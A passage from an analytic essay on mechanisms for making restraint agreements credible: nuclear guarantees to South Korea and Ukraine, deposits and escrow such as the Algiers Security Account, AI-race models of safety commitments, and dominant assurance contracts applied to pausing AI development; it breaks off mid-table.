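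Protectors mostly give guarantees to countries in danger, which have the most reason to want a bomb, so simple counts of protected countries that considered one can make guarantees look ineffective even if they work. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Lanoszka estimates that about thirty states have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945 and that more than half of them were aligned with the United States.

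An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 40 countries are threatened and 100 are safe. Without a guarantee, half the threatened countries and 5 percent of the safe ones seek a bomb. A guarantee reduces the share among threatened countries to a third. If 30 of the threatened countries have guarantees, 10 of them will seek a bomb, or 33 percent. Of the 110 countries without guarantees, 10 will (5 threatened and 5 safe), or 9 percent. Protected countries seem almost four times as likely to seek a bomb, even though the guarantee made each of them less likely to.

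Researchers can adjust for how threatened each country is, but their measures of threat are crude, and the bias can also run the other way. A protector may refuse to guarantee a country that insists on having a bomb, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are. Only about thirty countries have ever considered nuclear weapons, so a few doubtful classifications could also change a result. Guarantees plausibly slow proliferation, but the statistics alone are too weak to establish this.

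Even a completely reliable guarantee might not stop a country from wanting its own nuclear weapons. In a survey experiment in Britain, more credible American nuclear guarantees made people more afraid that the United States would draw their country into a war, and more willing to invest in British nuclear weapons. Britain already has a nuclear arsenal, so this result may not apply to countries without one.

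### South Korea since 2023

The old doubts returned as North Korea's arsenal grew. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat got worse. In April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration. The United States promised to make every effort to consult South Korea before using nuclear weapons on the peninsula, agreed to a joint Nuclear Consultative Group for planning, and said it would show its nuclear forces in the region more often. South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July an American submarine that carries nuclear missiles visited Busan.

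The declaration gave South Korea no veto over American decisions, and the United States did not bring back the nuclear weapons it had removed in 1991. Its main purpose was to make South Koreans more confident in a promise they already had. It is hard to say how well it worked. Polls still find that roughly seven in ten South Koreans favour having their own nuclear weapons, though people may answer differently when a pollster mentions sanctions or the loss of the alliance.

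President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, does not want nuclear weapons, but he has asked for nuclear-powered submarines and for the right to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. President Trump backed all three after their October 2025 summit. In November 2026 South Korea's arms procurement agency approved the plan to buy the submarines. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project* reports that work should begin in 2027, that the first submarine should enter service in the late 2030s, and that a minister put the cost at about $21 billion.

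South Korea still has no fuel for its planned nuclear submarines. Talks on the submarines, enrichment and reprocessing opened in June 2026, but a second round due in July had not taken place by November. The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026) describes the government's plan to seek a separate military agreement, like Australia's, instead of renegotiating its civilian nuclear agreement with Washington. Congress may object. Four Democratic senators warned Trump in January that the plan could undermine American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, and their party won both chambers in the November elections.

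The submarines would use uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. South Korea has no enrichment plant, so the submarine fuel alone would bring it little closer to a weapon. An enrichment plant would matter much more, because it would give South Korea latent capacity to fall back on if the alliance failed. Having both the plant and the submarines would be more sensitive still, because a country can withdraw naval fuel from normal inspection.

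Talk of building a bomb may make even the fuel harder to get. Eliot Kang, a former American official, warned in Lee (2026), *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, that it could complicate the negotiations. The two governments also disagree about who should command South Korean forces in wartime. At present an American would, which gives the United States some protection against entrapment, but South Korea wants the command back. *South Korea's nuclear submarine plan faces new hurdles*, a Korea JoongAng Daily editorial, urges the South Korean government to repair trust with Washington before it worries about schedules.

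### What Ukraine gave up and what it got

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and about 40 heavy bombers on its territory. Only Russia and the United States had more. Ukraine also had thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, which had all gone to Russia by May 1992.

Ukraine possessed the long-range weapons but could not fire them because Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine took administrative charge of the units that guarded and serviced the weapons, and its leaders wanted a technical way to block a launch from their soil. Parliament claimed ownership of the weapons in 1993, partly to get more in return for giving them up.

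In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's power stations, beginning with 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Russia also wrote off part of Ukraine's energy debt. The United States promised at least $175 million to dismantle the missiles and their silos. That March President Clinton raised American aid to $700 million, half of it for dismantling. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

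Ukraine also wanted a binding security guarantee. American officials were unwilling to promise to fight for Ukraine and doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty that made that promise. Instead, on 5 December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to attack it, and not to use economic pressure to make it give up its sovereign rights. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it joined a nuclear power in an attack. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would ask the UN Security Council to act at once. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

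The English text of the Budapest Memorandum calls its promises "assurances", while the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that also means "guarantees". American negotiators put on record that they understood the Ukrainian and Russian wording in the weaker English sense. Bowen and Lentini cite the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who defines a security assurance as a state's attempt to convince another state either that it will not harm the other's security or that it will not allow harm to it. The memorandum's promises are almost all of the first kind.

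A protector's promise of help raises S. Russia's promise not to attack could only raise p, Ukraine's estimate of the chance that Russia would restrain, and Russia had reason to make that promise whether or not it intended to keep it. The memorandum promised outside action against an attacker only in response to nuclear threats, and only through the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Ukraine therefore remained nearly as exposed as before to the country it feared most.

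The fuel and money had one advantage over the promises, because nobody could take them back later. In the standard example, a payment of 1 that is sure to arrive raises both R and S for a restrainer and cuts the trust threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. A promise of help worth 4 that has an even chance of being kept lowers the threshold by the same amount. But a few hundred million dollars was very little compared with what Ukraine stood to lose in a war.

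### Whether Ukraine could have kept the weapons

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent. He thought Ukraine could not hold off Russia with conventional forces and no other state would give it a meaningful guarantee. Both predictions seem more accurate now than they did then, although Ukraine's conventional forces have done more than almost anyone expected.

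Ukraine had some of what it needed, including factories that had built Soviet long-range missiles and guidance systems, experienced nuclear physicists, and soldiers with custody of the warheads. By some estimates, it could have bypassed the Russian controls in a year or two. The bombers' cruise missiles would have been more useful against Russia than the intercontinental missiles, which were designed to reach the United States and poorly suited to targets as close as Moscow.

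Ukraine could not make new nuclear warheads or test them. The existing ones needed regular servicing that only Russia could provide, and many would have reached the end of their service life within the decade. Prices in Ukraine rose about a hundredfold in 1993, and keeping the weapons would have meant losing Western aid when the country needed it most. Ukraine also relied on Russia for much of its energy.

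Most of the dispute is about cost and risk, since Ukraine could probably have gained control of a few nuclear weapons. The most dangerous period would have been the year or two in which it was visibly trying to do so but could not yet fire any. Russia would have had a strong reason to attack, and the United States would have had little desire to stop it. A Ukraine that came through that period might well have deterred the invasions of 2014 and 2022, but its leaders had to decide without knowing whether it would come through. The terms Ukraine accepted are easier to criticise, because it could give up the weapons only once and much of what it received in return was promises.

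### 2014, 2022 and the new guarantees

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and then backed a war in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine called for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum, but Russia's foreign minister would not take part. President Putin argued that the revolution in Kyiv might have created a new state, with which Russia had signed no agreements. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions but did not intervene militarily, which they had never promised to do.

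On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. This time Ukraine received a great deal of help, including nearly $67 billion in American military aid by January 2025, though no Western government sent combat troops. The aid helped Ukraine survive, but it did not deter the invasion, because nobody had committed to it in advance and help cannot deter an attacker who does not expect it.

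The guarantees under discussion in late 2026 are meant to commit Ukraine's partners in advance. Trump's envoy Jared Kushner has said the president is ready to consider an arrangement modelled on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. PRO TV Chișinău's *Trump ar putea oferi Ucrainei garanții de securitate* lists his conditions, including that the guarantee must serve American interests and make another Russian invasion very unlikely. *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the guarantee would also go before Congress. Approval by Congress would make the promise more embarrassing for a later president to break.

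But American negotiators have privately ruled out troops or bases in Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). Article 5 itself lets each ally decide what action to take, and a guarantee modelled on it could be vaguer still. President Zelensky says he does not understand what the American commitment would mean without troops. He also wants it to last for decades, well beyond Trump's time in office. His doubts fit Lanoszka's account of how allies judge such promises.

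European governments have considered sending a force after a ceasefire. Russia has said it would treat foreign troops in Ukraine as a legitimate target, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, says any guarantee has to be acceptable to Russia. Russia's acceptance may be the hardest condition to meet, because a guarantee reduces Ukraine's exposure only if another attack would bring Russia serious losses, and that is also Russia's reason to reject it. Russia might still accept a guarantee in exchange for something such as territory, and American negotiators have asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas region in return for NATO membership.

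On 30 November 2026, after talks in Kyiv with NATO's top commander in Europe, Zelensky said the guarantees were taking "a much more concrete form", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Security guarantees 'taking on more concrete form,' Zelensky says*. He had still not seen written commitments. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons left to give up and is now deciding whether to accept a peace settlement, but the calculation is similar. In the standard example, a party that sees only a one-in-five chance of its rival keeping an agreement would need to be almost 90 percent sure of its protector's help. After Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022, Ukraine may put the chance of Russia keeping an agreement even lower than one in five.

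## Deposits and escrow that compensate the exploited party

A guarantor decides whether to help only after a breach, when helping may have become dangerous. A deposit avoids this problem because the party that might cheat hands over the money in advance. Home buyers and building contractors routinely place money in escrow, with a neutral third party, and get it back once they have done what they promised.

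### Moving the cheat's money to the victim

Suppose two rivals agree to restrain AI development and each deposits the same sum, D, with a third party. The agreement starts only when both have paid. If only one pays, the third party returns its money. At the end of an agreed period, a judge decides who kept to the terms. If only one rival did, it receives both deposits. If both did, each gets its own deposit back. The same happens if neither did, because neither then has a claim on the other.

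The lone racer's payoff falls from T to T − D and the lone restrainer's rises from S to S + D, while R and P stay the same. In the standard example, where R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0, exposure becomes 4 − D and the gain from keeping faith becomes 2 + D. The trust threshold is therefore (4 − D)/6. Restraint is risk dominant when

10 + D > (8 − D) + 4,

so any deposit above 1 is enough, compared with more than 2 when an outsider pays.

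A deposit, unlike an outsider's payment, can also work in a prisoner's dilemma. If T is 12 instead of 8, a deposit above 2 makes it unprofitable to cheat a rival who restrains, and a deposit above 3 makes restraint risk dominant.

A fine that goes to a treasury lowers T without raising S. Its effect depends on what happens when both sides race.

| Rule | S | T | P | Trust threshold | Deposit must exceed |
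|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone racer's deposit goes to the restrainer | D | 8 − D | 4 | (4 − D)/6 | 1 |
| Lone racer's deposit goes to a treasury | 0 | 8 − D | 4 | 4/(6 + D) | 2 |
| Every racer's deposit goes to a treasury | 0 | 8 − D | 4 − D | (4 − D)/6 | 1 |

Fining every racer deters racing as well as compensation does, since it makes the joint race less attractive. But the lone restrainer receives no compensation, and if the agreement collapses and both sides race, both lose the deposits they would have kept under a compensation scheme. A party that doubts the agreement will last therefore has a good reason not to sign.

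A large enough deposit also answers Aumann's objection to mere talk, because it makes signing evidence that a party intends to show restraint. In the example, a deposit above 4 pushes T − D below P. A party that planned to race would then rather face a racing rival than a trusting one, so it has no reason to sign.

The two deposits need not be equal. Each party's deposit reduces its own temptation to defect and its rival's exposure, so the side with more to lose should ask the other for a larger deposit.

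### Hostages and false claims

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson compared arrangements of this kind to an exchange of hostages. A supplier that builds a specialised plant for one customer may fear that the customer will cancel. The customer can reassure the supplier by putting up something it would lose by cancelling. But whoever holds a hostage may want to keep it. Williamson therefore advises a king who loves his two daughters equally to send the plainer one, because the other king will be less tempted to find an excuse to keep her.

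The ideal hostage is thus valuable to the giver and worth little to the receiver. A deposit meant to compensate the victim must instead be valuable to the victim, or it does not raise S. Any such deposit also rewards a false accusation. If both sides restrain, each gets 10, but a party that persuades the judge of a breach that never happened gets 10 + D. Leaving the deposit with a third party stops the accuser from just keeping it, but the arrangement then depends heavily on the judge.

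Missed breaches are easier to allow for, because larger deposits can offset them. If the judge catches only a fraction q of breaches, each deposit D is worth q × D in expectation, and restraint is risk dominant when D exceeds 1/q. Deposits must therefore exceed 2 if the judge catches half the breaches, and 4 if the judge catches a quarter.

### Deposits in theory and in the laboratory

Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, worked out a version for any number of parties, with climate treaties in mind. Suppose four countries each promise 20 units of emission cuts. Each unit costs 1 to the country that makes the cut and is worth 0.4 to each of the four. A country that breaks its promise saves 20 and loses 8 in benefits, a net gain of 12, so a deposit above 12 makes keeping the promise its best choice whatever the others do. The holder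 only has to keep each deposit until the depositor shows that it has complied, so it doesn't need to collect fines.

In their scheme, the fund keeps the forfeited money, and countries that kept their promises get none of it. The scheme begins only if every country pays, so no country can end up committing alone. (A different kind of contract also pays a bonus when too few join.) However, if the fund charges even a small fee, paying the deposit becomes another assurance game, because a country that expects others to stay away will stay away too.

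The parties must also be able to afford the deposit and the promised effort at the same time. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing the work into steps. If the four countries cut 5 units a year for four years, a deposit just above 3 is enough each year, and the holder can return it in time for the next step.

In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested deposits in the laboratory, which Gerber and Wichardt had not done. Players decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, then chose how much to contribute to a public good. Groups came close to the best possible result when the agreement took effect only if everyone joined. When it could start with only some of the players, deposits were far less effective and sometimes did harm, probably partly because players outside the agreement had nothing to forfeit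 and could benefit from the members' contributions. Similarly, deposits between two AI companies would not restrain a third.

A later experiment, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), found that deposits helped even when they were too small to make cheating unprofitable. Cherry and McEvoy conclude that paying a deposit helps players coordinate, which suggests that paying reassures others.

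*Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) is the closest laboratory test of compensation, though it used binding offers instead of deposits. Each player first offered to pay the other for cooperating. Suppose both offer H. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one cooperates, that player receives H and pays nothing. The payoffs are therefore R, S + H, T − H and P, the same as with equal deposits.

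Charness and colleagues ran nine sessions with 16 students each at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each student played 25 rounds of one of three games, with partners and roles changing at random. Cooperation rates in the three games rose from 16, 18 and 11 percent without offers to 54, 68 and 43 percent with them. In an earlier experiment, Andreoni and Varian (*Preplay contracting in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, 1999) found a rise from 26 to 50 percent.

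Offers that exactly cancelled the temptation to cheat were much less effective than larger ones. Cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points higher when both offers exceeded that minimum. This fits the theory, because a player who gains nothing by cooperating has a trust threshold of 1. But the players chose the offers themselves, so part of the difference may be because those who already meant to cooperate made larger offers. The students were also unusually able, because the experimenters recruited for high grades or training in mathematics and science.

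It matters that the payment depends on what the other party does. Servátka, Tucker and Vadovič (2009), in *Does giving a deposit increase trust and trustworthiness?*, tested a deposit that the recipient kept in any case. Player B could first give player A his whole $10 endowment, and 26 of 34 did. A could then send B up to $10, which the experimenters tripled, and B decided how much to return. The A players who received the deposit sent $7.31 on average, compared with $4.73 in a control group where A started with $20 and B with nothing. The deposit made A more willing to trust, but B did not become detectably more trustworthy. This makes sense, because B had lost the $10 whether he returned anything or not.

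Servátka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bracht and Feltovich with the opposite design. B put money in escrow and lost it if he kept the whole surplus, but A received none of it. The size of the deposit mattered most, and whether B chose it or the experimenters imposed it made little difference.

### The Algiers escrow

Iran and the United States have used an escrow account despite being enemies. In January 1981 Algeria brokered the Algiers Accords, which freed 52 American hostages in Iran. The United States had frozen Iranian assets, and American companies had claims against Iran for unpaid contracts and seized property. The accords set up a tribunal in The Hague to hear these claims and a Security Account to pay the awards.

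Only Iran funded the account. As Iran's money came back from banks in the United States, half went into the account until the balance reached $1 billion, and Iran received the rest. Algeria's central bank acted as escrow agent, while a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held the money. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to restore it to that level. Each government appointed three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six chose the other three.

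The account paid American claimants more than $2 billion. Iran replenished it for about a decade, partly from the interest it earned. In late 1992 the balance fell below the minimum and Iran stopped restoring it. The United States complained to the tribunal. In 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had to top up the account, but it had no way to make Iran pay.

The Security Account shows that two hostile governments can agree on a holder and a judge, and that the holder will pay. It is weak evidence on whether a deposit deters cheating, because the awards were for losses that had mostly already happened. Iran also had an unusual reason to agree, since the United States controlled the money and would otherwise have kept it frozen. The initial deposit, which came from those frozen funds, proved more reliable than Iran's promise to add more later, so parties to an AI agreement would do better to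 collect the full deposit at the start.

### Commitments in a model of the AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two companies compete for a large prize, B, and can promise to develop AI safely. Safe development costs extra and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development moves at a higher speed, s. If both companies develop safely, the race lasts W rounds on average. A company that wins by developing unsafely has a probability p_r of losing everything in a disaster.

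When the prize is large enough, the smaller costs and benefits along the way hardly matter. Measured in units of B/W, the payoffs are:

- R = 1/2, because two safe companies share the prize.
- S = 0, because a safe company loses to an unsafe one.
- T = s × (1 − p_r).
- P = s × (1 − p_r)/2.

Joint safety is better than a joint race when R exceeds P, which means p_r > 1 − 1/s. It is risk dominant when R + S exceeds T + P, which means p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5 these thresholds are 1/3 and 7/9. When p_r is between them, companies would be better off if both were safe, but those that imitate their more successful rivals end up racing.

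That range contains two different games. Below 2/3, T exceeds R and the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2/3 and 7/9 they face an assurance game in which racing is risk dominant. The model also gives the smallest deposit that would make safety risk dominant if it went to the exploited company:

| p_r | T | P | Game | Deposit needed, as a share of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma | 85% |
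| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Prisoner's dilemma | 62.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.225 | Assurance game, racing risk dominant | 17.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Assurance game, safety risk dominant | None |

At p_r = 0.5, each company would have to deposit more than three-fifths of what it expects to earn if both are safe, and it would need that money before anyone had won the prize.

Han and colleagues use a different penalty. Before the race, each company can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment binds only if both agree. In the model, some companies refuse to commit and race openly, some commit and then cheat, some develop safely without committing, and some keep their commitment but leave punishment to others. In the lower part of the range between 1/3 and 7/9, the most successful strategy is to commit, develop safely with a partner who also commits, punish that partner if it cheats, and race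 against any company that refuses to commit.

Because of the last part of that strategy, a company that refuses to sign faces a racing rival and cannot exploit a safe one. A company that signs and cheats suffers the penalty. Without voluntary commitments, the same punishment falls on every unsafe company, including those in races where p_r is below 1/3 and, in the model, fast development is better for everyone. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Voluntary commitments avoid it because companies can openly decline to sign.

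This conclusion depends on a disaster harming only the company that causes it. If a disaster can also kill bystanders or ruin the other company, speed stops being worthwhile at a risk lower than 1/3. A company that honestly declines to sign may then be endangering everyone else.

The penalty slows both the cheat and the victim who imposes it, but transfers nothing to the victim. In one of the main cases, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the victim's from 1 to 0.7, so the victim overtakes the cheat and wins the whole prize. Although the victim finishes later, its payoff is about 0.7, compared with 0.5 from joint safety, which gives it a reason to provoke a breach. In the other main case, the cheat still slows to 0.5, but punishing it stops the victim altogether, so the victim gets nothing and some cheats survive.

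An outside institution can impose the penalty with no loss to the victim. If the penalty cuts the cheat's speed by 1, the cheat moves at 0.5 and the victim at 1. If it cuts the cheat's speed by only 0.5, both move at 1, and the model produces less safety where it is most needed.

It is not obvious how anyone would slow an AI company in practice. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same race, suggests reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge with the offender. Neither seems likely to cut a leading company's speed by two-thirds. The paper also considers rewards, such as lending staff to a safe competitor, which raise R instead of lowering T.

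Some of the same researchers had studied direct compensation before they turned to AI. In *Good agreements make good friends* (2013), Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts modelled players who propose a deal before a prisoner's dilemma, pay to arrange it, and receive compensation if a partner accepts the deal and then defects. As long as the deal was not too expensive to arrange, it produced more cooperation than punishment without a prior agreement, especially when the partners shared the cost. In the AI model, the penalty is a loss of speed rather than a payment to the victim, perhaps because speed decides who wins.

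### What AI developers could deposit

Cash is the simplest deposit. It keeps its value even if the depositor fails, and a company that loses a few months to a cheating rival could spend the money on computing power and staff. But if too few chips are for sale, the company cannot use the money to make up the lost time.

A company can deposit its own shares, which are worth more if breaking the agreement makes it enormously profitable, so the victim owns part of the gains. However, shares give the victim little control over what the company does, they may be worthless after a disaster, and governments have none to offer.

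Chips would work more like the penalty in Han and colleagues' model. Each side could place some of its AI chips in a third country, and the victim of a breach would gain the use of both sets, which would slow the cheat and speed up the victim. The chips would need regular replacement, because newer ones soon make them less valuable. Judging by the Security Account, a promise to keep topping up a deposit is the first to fail. Owners would also lose a lot of useful work if their chips sat idle, although the holder could let each side use its own for permitted purposes until a breach occurred.

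A company could also deposit a copy of its model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI system has learned. It would keep the original, so it would lose only its exclusive use of the model. The victim could use the weights to catch up, but a company that cheated would be unlikely to deposit the new model that gave it the lead. The holder would need fresh copies and some way to check that they were genuine. It would also become an attractive target for thieves, and releasing a dangerous model would give more people access to it. Deposited weights are close to the opposite of Williamson's ideal hostage, since the depositor gives up little and the receiver may gain a lot.

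Two companies in the same country could leave their deposits with a bank and rely on the country's courts to enforce the contract. Competition law may be a bigger obstacle than finding someone to hold the deposits. Charness and colleagues warn that binding side payments can also help firms collude against their customers. An agreement between rivals to slow down would look suspicious to a regulator, so the companies would probably need official permission.

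The two governments would need a holder that neither could intimidate. Under the Algiers Accords, the holder was a country that both sides trusted enough to mediate. Such a holder may be harder to find now, because Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and China would have reason to worry about any deposit within their reach. Each side could leave its deposit in a different neutral country, but both holders would then have to follow the same judge's rulings.

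The judge could be a panel like the one in The Hague, but it would have to work much faster, since that tribunal was still hearing disputes between the two governments more than forty years after it began. An AI agreement would need clear limits that a judge could apply within days, such as a cap on the computing power used in one training run. Inspectors would have to supply the evidence. Gerber and Wichardt's rule, which makes the depositor prove that it complied, would help when evidence is missing, but it would also put at risk an honest party with good reasons to keep some of its work secret.

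### When no payment is enough

All these deposits depend on the exploited party still being able to use the compensation. Suppose that restraining alone would leave a country at its rival's mercy, so that S is −100 instead of 0 in the standard example. The smallest deposit that makes restraint risk dominant then rises from 1 to 51, more than five times what joint restraint is worth to either side. Raising the exploited party's payoff to that of an open race would take a deposit of 104.

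A rival with a decisive lead might also stop the payment by threatening the deposit's holder or taking the money back. The deposit would then be worth least in the case the restraining party fears most. Chips held by the victim would be safer than money held by a third party, but a rival with a large enough lead could overcome that protection too.

Deposits are more promising while a breach brings only a modest advantage. As with emission cuts, the parties could divide restraint into short periods, so that a party that cheated would gain at most a few months before it risked losing its deposit. This works only if the judge notices a breach before the lead becomes decisive and no single step is large enough to win the race.

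### A share in the winner

Companies could also buy shares in each other in advance. If each owns 20 percent of the other in the standard example, a company that races alone keeps 6.4 of its payoff of 8, and the company that restrains receives the other 1.6. This lowers the trust threshold from 2/3 to 0.4, and any share above 12.5 percent makes restraint risk dominant. No judge has to decide whether a company broke the agreement, because the shares pay whenever the other company does well. But competition authorities dislike such holdings, and governments may forbid them between companies in hostile countries. The shares also protect the company that restrained only as long as the winner respects its shareholders' rights.

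In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a broader form of sharing, the Windfall Clause, under which companies would promise in advance to give society a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. The clause makes winning less valuable, but if joint restraint also leads to huge profits, it lowers R as well as T. A rival company gains only if it is among the beneficiaries, though a country left behind might have a stronger claim to a share. Han and colleagues point out that such a scheme would need substantial new legal institutions. It also lacks the main advantage of a deposit, because there are no profits to hold when companies sign.

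## Dominant assurance contracts

Gerber and Wichardt's deposit scheme can fail because a country that expects the others not to join may not pay its deposit. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in which an outside sponsor pays the parties that signed if too few others did.

### Agreements that wait for enough signatures

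An ordinary assurance contract binds nobody until enough parties have signed. Tabarrok's example is a town that needs a dike. Each resident gets 900 if everyone helps build it and 0 if nobody does. A resident who stays home while the others build gets 950, and one who works alone loses 100 because a half-built dike is useless. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with R = 900, T = 950, P = 0 and S = −100 in the notation used so far.

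Suppose the mayor asks volunteers to come to the town hall and promises to start work only if enough of them come. S rises from −100 to 0, because nobody wastes effort on a dike that will fail. But a resident who expects enough others to come still prefers to stay home. If the mayor requires the whole town to agree, a single refusal stops the work, so T falls to 0 as well.

Residents then have very little to lose by agreeing, but even a small cost can deter them. If the walk to the town hall costs 10, a resident should go only if the chance that everybody else agrees is above 10/900, or about 1 percent. In a town of 25 people who are each 80 percent likely to agree, that chance is about half of 1 percent, so residents who work this out stay at home and the town floods.

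### The sponsor's offer

In Tabarrok's contract, the sponsor sets a fee, a bonus and a quorum (the number of signatures required). If enough parties sign, each signer pays the fee and the sponsor provides the good. If too few sign, the signers owe nothing and the sponsor pays each of them the bonus.

Suppose the contract takes effect only if every party signs. If all the others sign, a party that also signs gets the value of the good minus the fee, while refusing makes the contract fail and earns nothing. If at least one other party refuses, the contract fails anyway, and signing earns the bonus. Signing is better in both cases as long as the fee is below the value of the good, so nobody has to guess what the others will do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, which gives the contract its name.

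If everyone signs, the sponsor pays no bonus. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, where a promise to repay savers prevents the bank run that would make the promise expensive. A sponsor with no competitors can charge almost the full value of the good and keep whatever is left after building it. Competition would push the fee down to each signer's share of the cost.

### Four AI developers

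Let four developers each get 4 from an open race and 10 from a joint pause. The contract starts the pause only if all four sign, and signing costs each of them 0.5 in legal work and worried investors. The sponsor charges no fee. One developer's payoffs are:

| | Other three all sign | At least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | 4 | 4 |
| **Signs, no bonus** | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| **Signs, bonus of 1** | 9.5 | 4.5 |

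With the bonus, signing is better in both columns. Without it, signing is still better if the developer thinks there is more than a 1 in 12 chance that the other three will all sign. This is the case if it thinks each of them is at least 44 percent likely to sign, independently of the others. The bonus therefore changes only a very pessimistic developer's decision. It matters more in large groups, where unanimity is much less likely.

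A comment on the forum post *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* similarly objects that the bonus is hardly necessary if everyone has to sign and doesn't stop free riding if some don't have to. Both points are largely right for a small group, although a bonus could still help rivals who no longer trust each other.

Signing is a dominant strategy only for developers that want the joint pause, and a sponsor can't be sure which ones do. The next table assumes that each developer wants the pause, and therefore signs, with the probability shown, independently of the others. The last column gives the fee that would cover the sponsor's expected bonuses if it were payable only when the pause begins.

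| Chance that each developer signs | Chance that the pause begins | Expected bonuses | Break-even fee per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 81% | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 41% | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 6% | 1.75 | 7.00 |

If all four were certain to want the pause, a sponsor could charge each of them nearly 5.5 and make a profit of nearly 22. At 50 percent, the break-even fee is more than the pause is worth to any developer, so the sponsor has to expect a loss. A government that wants the pause for its own reasons might accept that loss.

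Tabarrok models private valuations by supposing that each party knows only its own value, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A profit-maximising sponsor then requires about half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. Tabarrok's formula implies that the profit grows with the square root of the group's size, although he writes that it grows in proportion to the size. With 100 people, the sponsor expects to make about 2 from a good worth 50 to them in total, and with 10,000 people, about 20 from a good worth 5,000. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that such contracts can't raise much money unless the sponsor can find many people who are certain to value the good above some minimum. There are few enough frontier developers for a sponsor to study each one.

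### When one developer can stay out

A quorum of four gives every developer a veto. If each is 80 percent likely to want the pause, lowering the quorum to three raises the chance of success from 41 to 82 percent, provided every developer that wants the pause still signs.

The developers may not all sign. Suppose that when three developers pause and the fourth openly races, the three get 6 each and the fourth gets 12. A developer that expects the other three to sign would then rather stay out, since 12 is better than the 9.5 it would get by signing. Tabarrok shows that the good is still provided in such cases if exactly the required number sign, and the rest benefit without signing. But each of the four would like to be the one that stays out. If they can't settle who it will be, and each signs at random with the probability that makes the others indifferent between signing and staying out,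 each signs 68 percent of the time and the pause begins only 62 percent of the time. Tabarrok sets aside this kind of outcome, but it might well occur among rival companies that cannot talk freely.

A lower quorum can also prevent the pause altogether. If one racing developer leaves the other three with a payoff of 2 each, less than they get from an open race, nobody wants to be the third to sign. Two developers sign and collect their bonuses, knowing that the pause will never start. The quorum therefore has to include every developer that could exploit the others' pause.

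### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Refunds alone seem to do little. In a laboratory game reported in *No Refund, No Problem* (2025), players contributed only slightly more when they automatically got their money back if total contributions missed the target. But contributions in that game earned a return even below the target, so players risked less than the lone dike builder.

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) studies a refund bonus proportional to each person's pledge. In theory, the group always funds the good as long as the total bonuses don't exceed its net value. Bonuses increased funding in the paper's experiment, and did so again in a 2019 experiment by the same researchers in which people could choose between several projects.

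Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) ran a larger study, *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, with Purdue University students in groups of ten. Each student privately learned what a project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. The group had two minutes to pledge 300, and everyone could see the pledges accumulate. If the group reached the target, every member received their value for the project, whether or not they had contributed. If it didn't, contributors got their pledges back. Two projects with different bonus rules ran side by side. Students earned about $26 on average.

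| Bonus if the campaign fails | Campaigns funded | Pledged by halfway | Average shortfall when the campaign failed | Average bonuses per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
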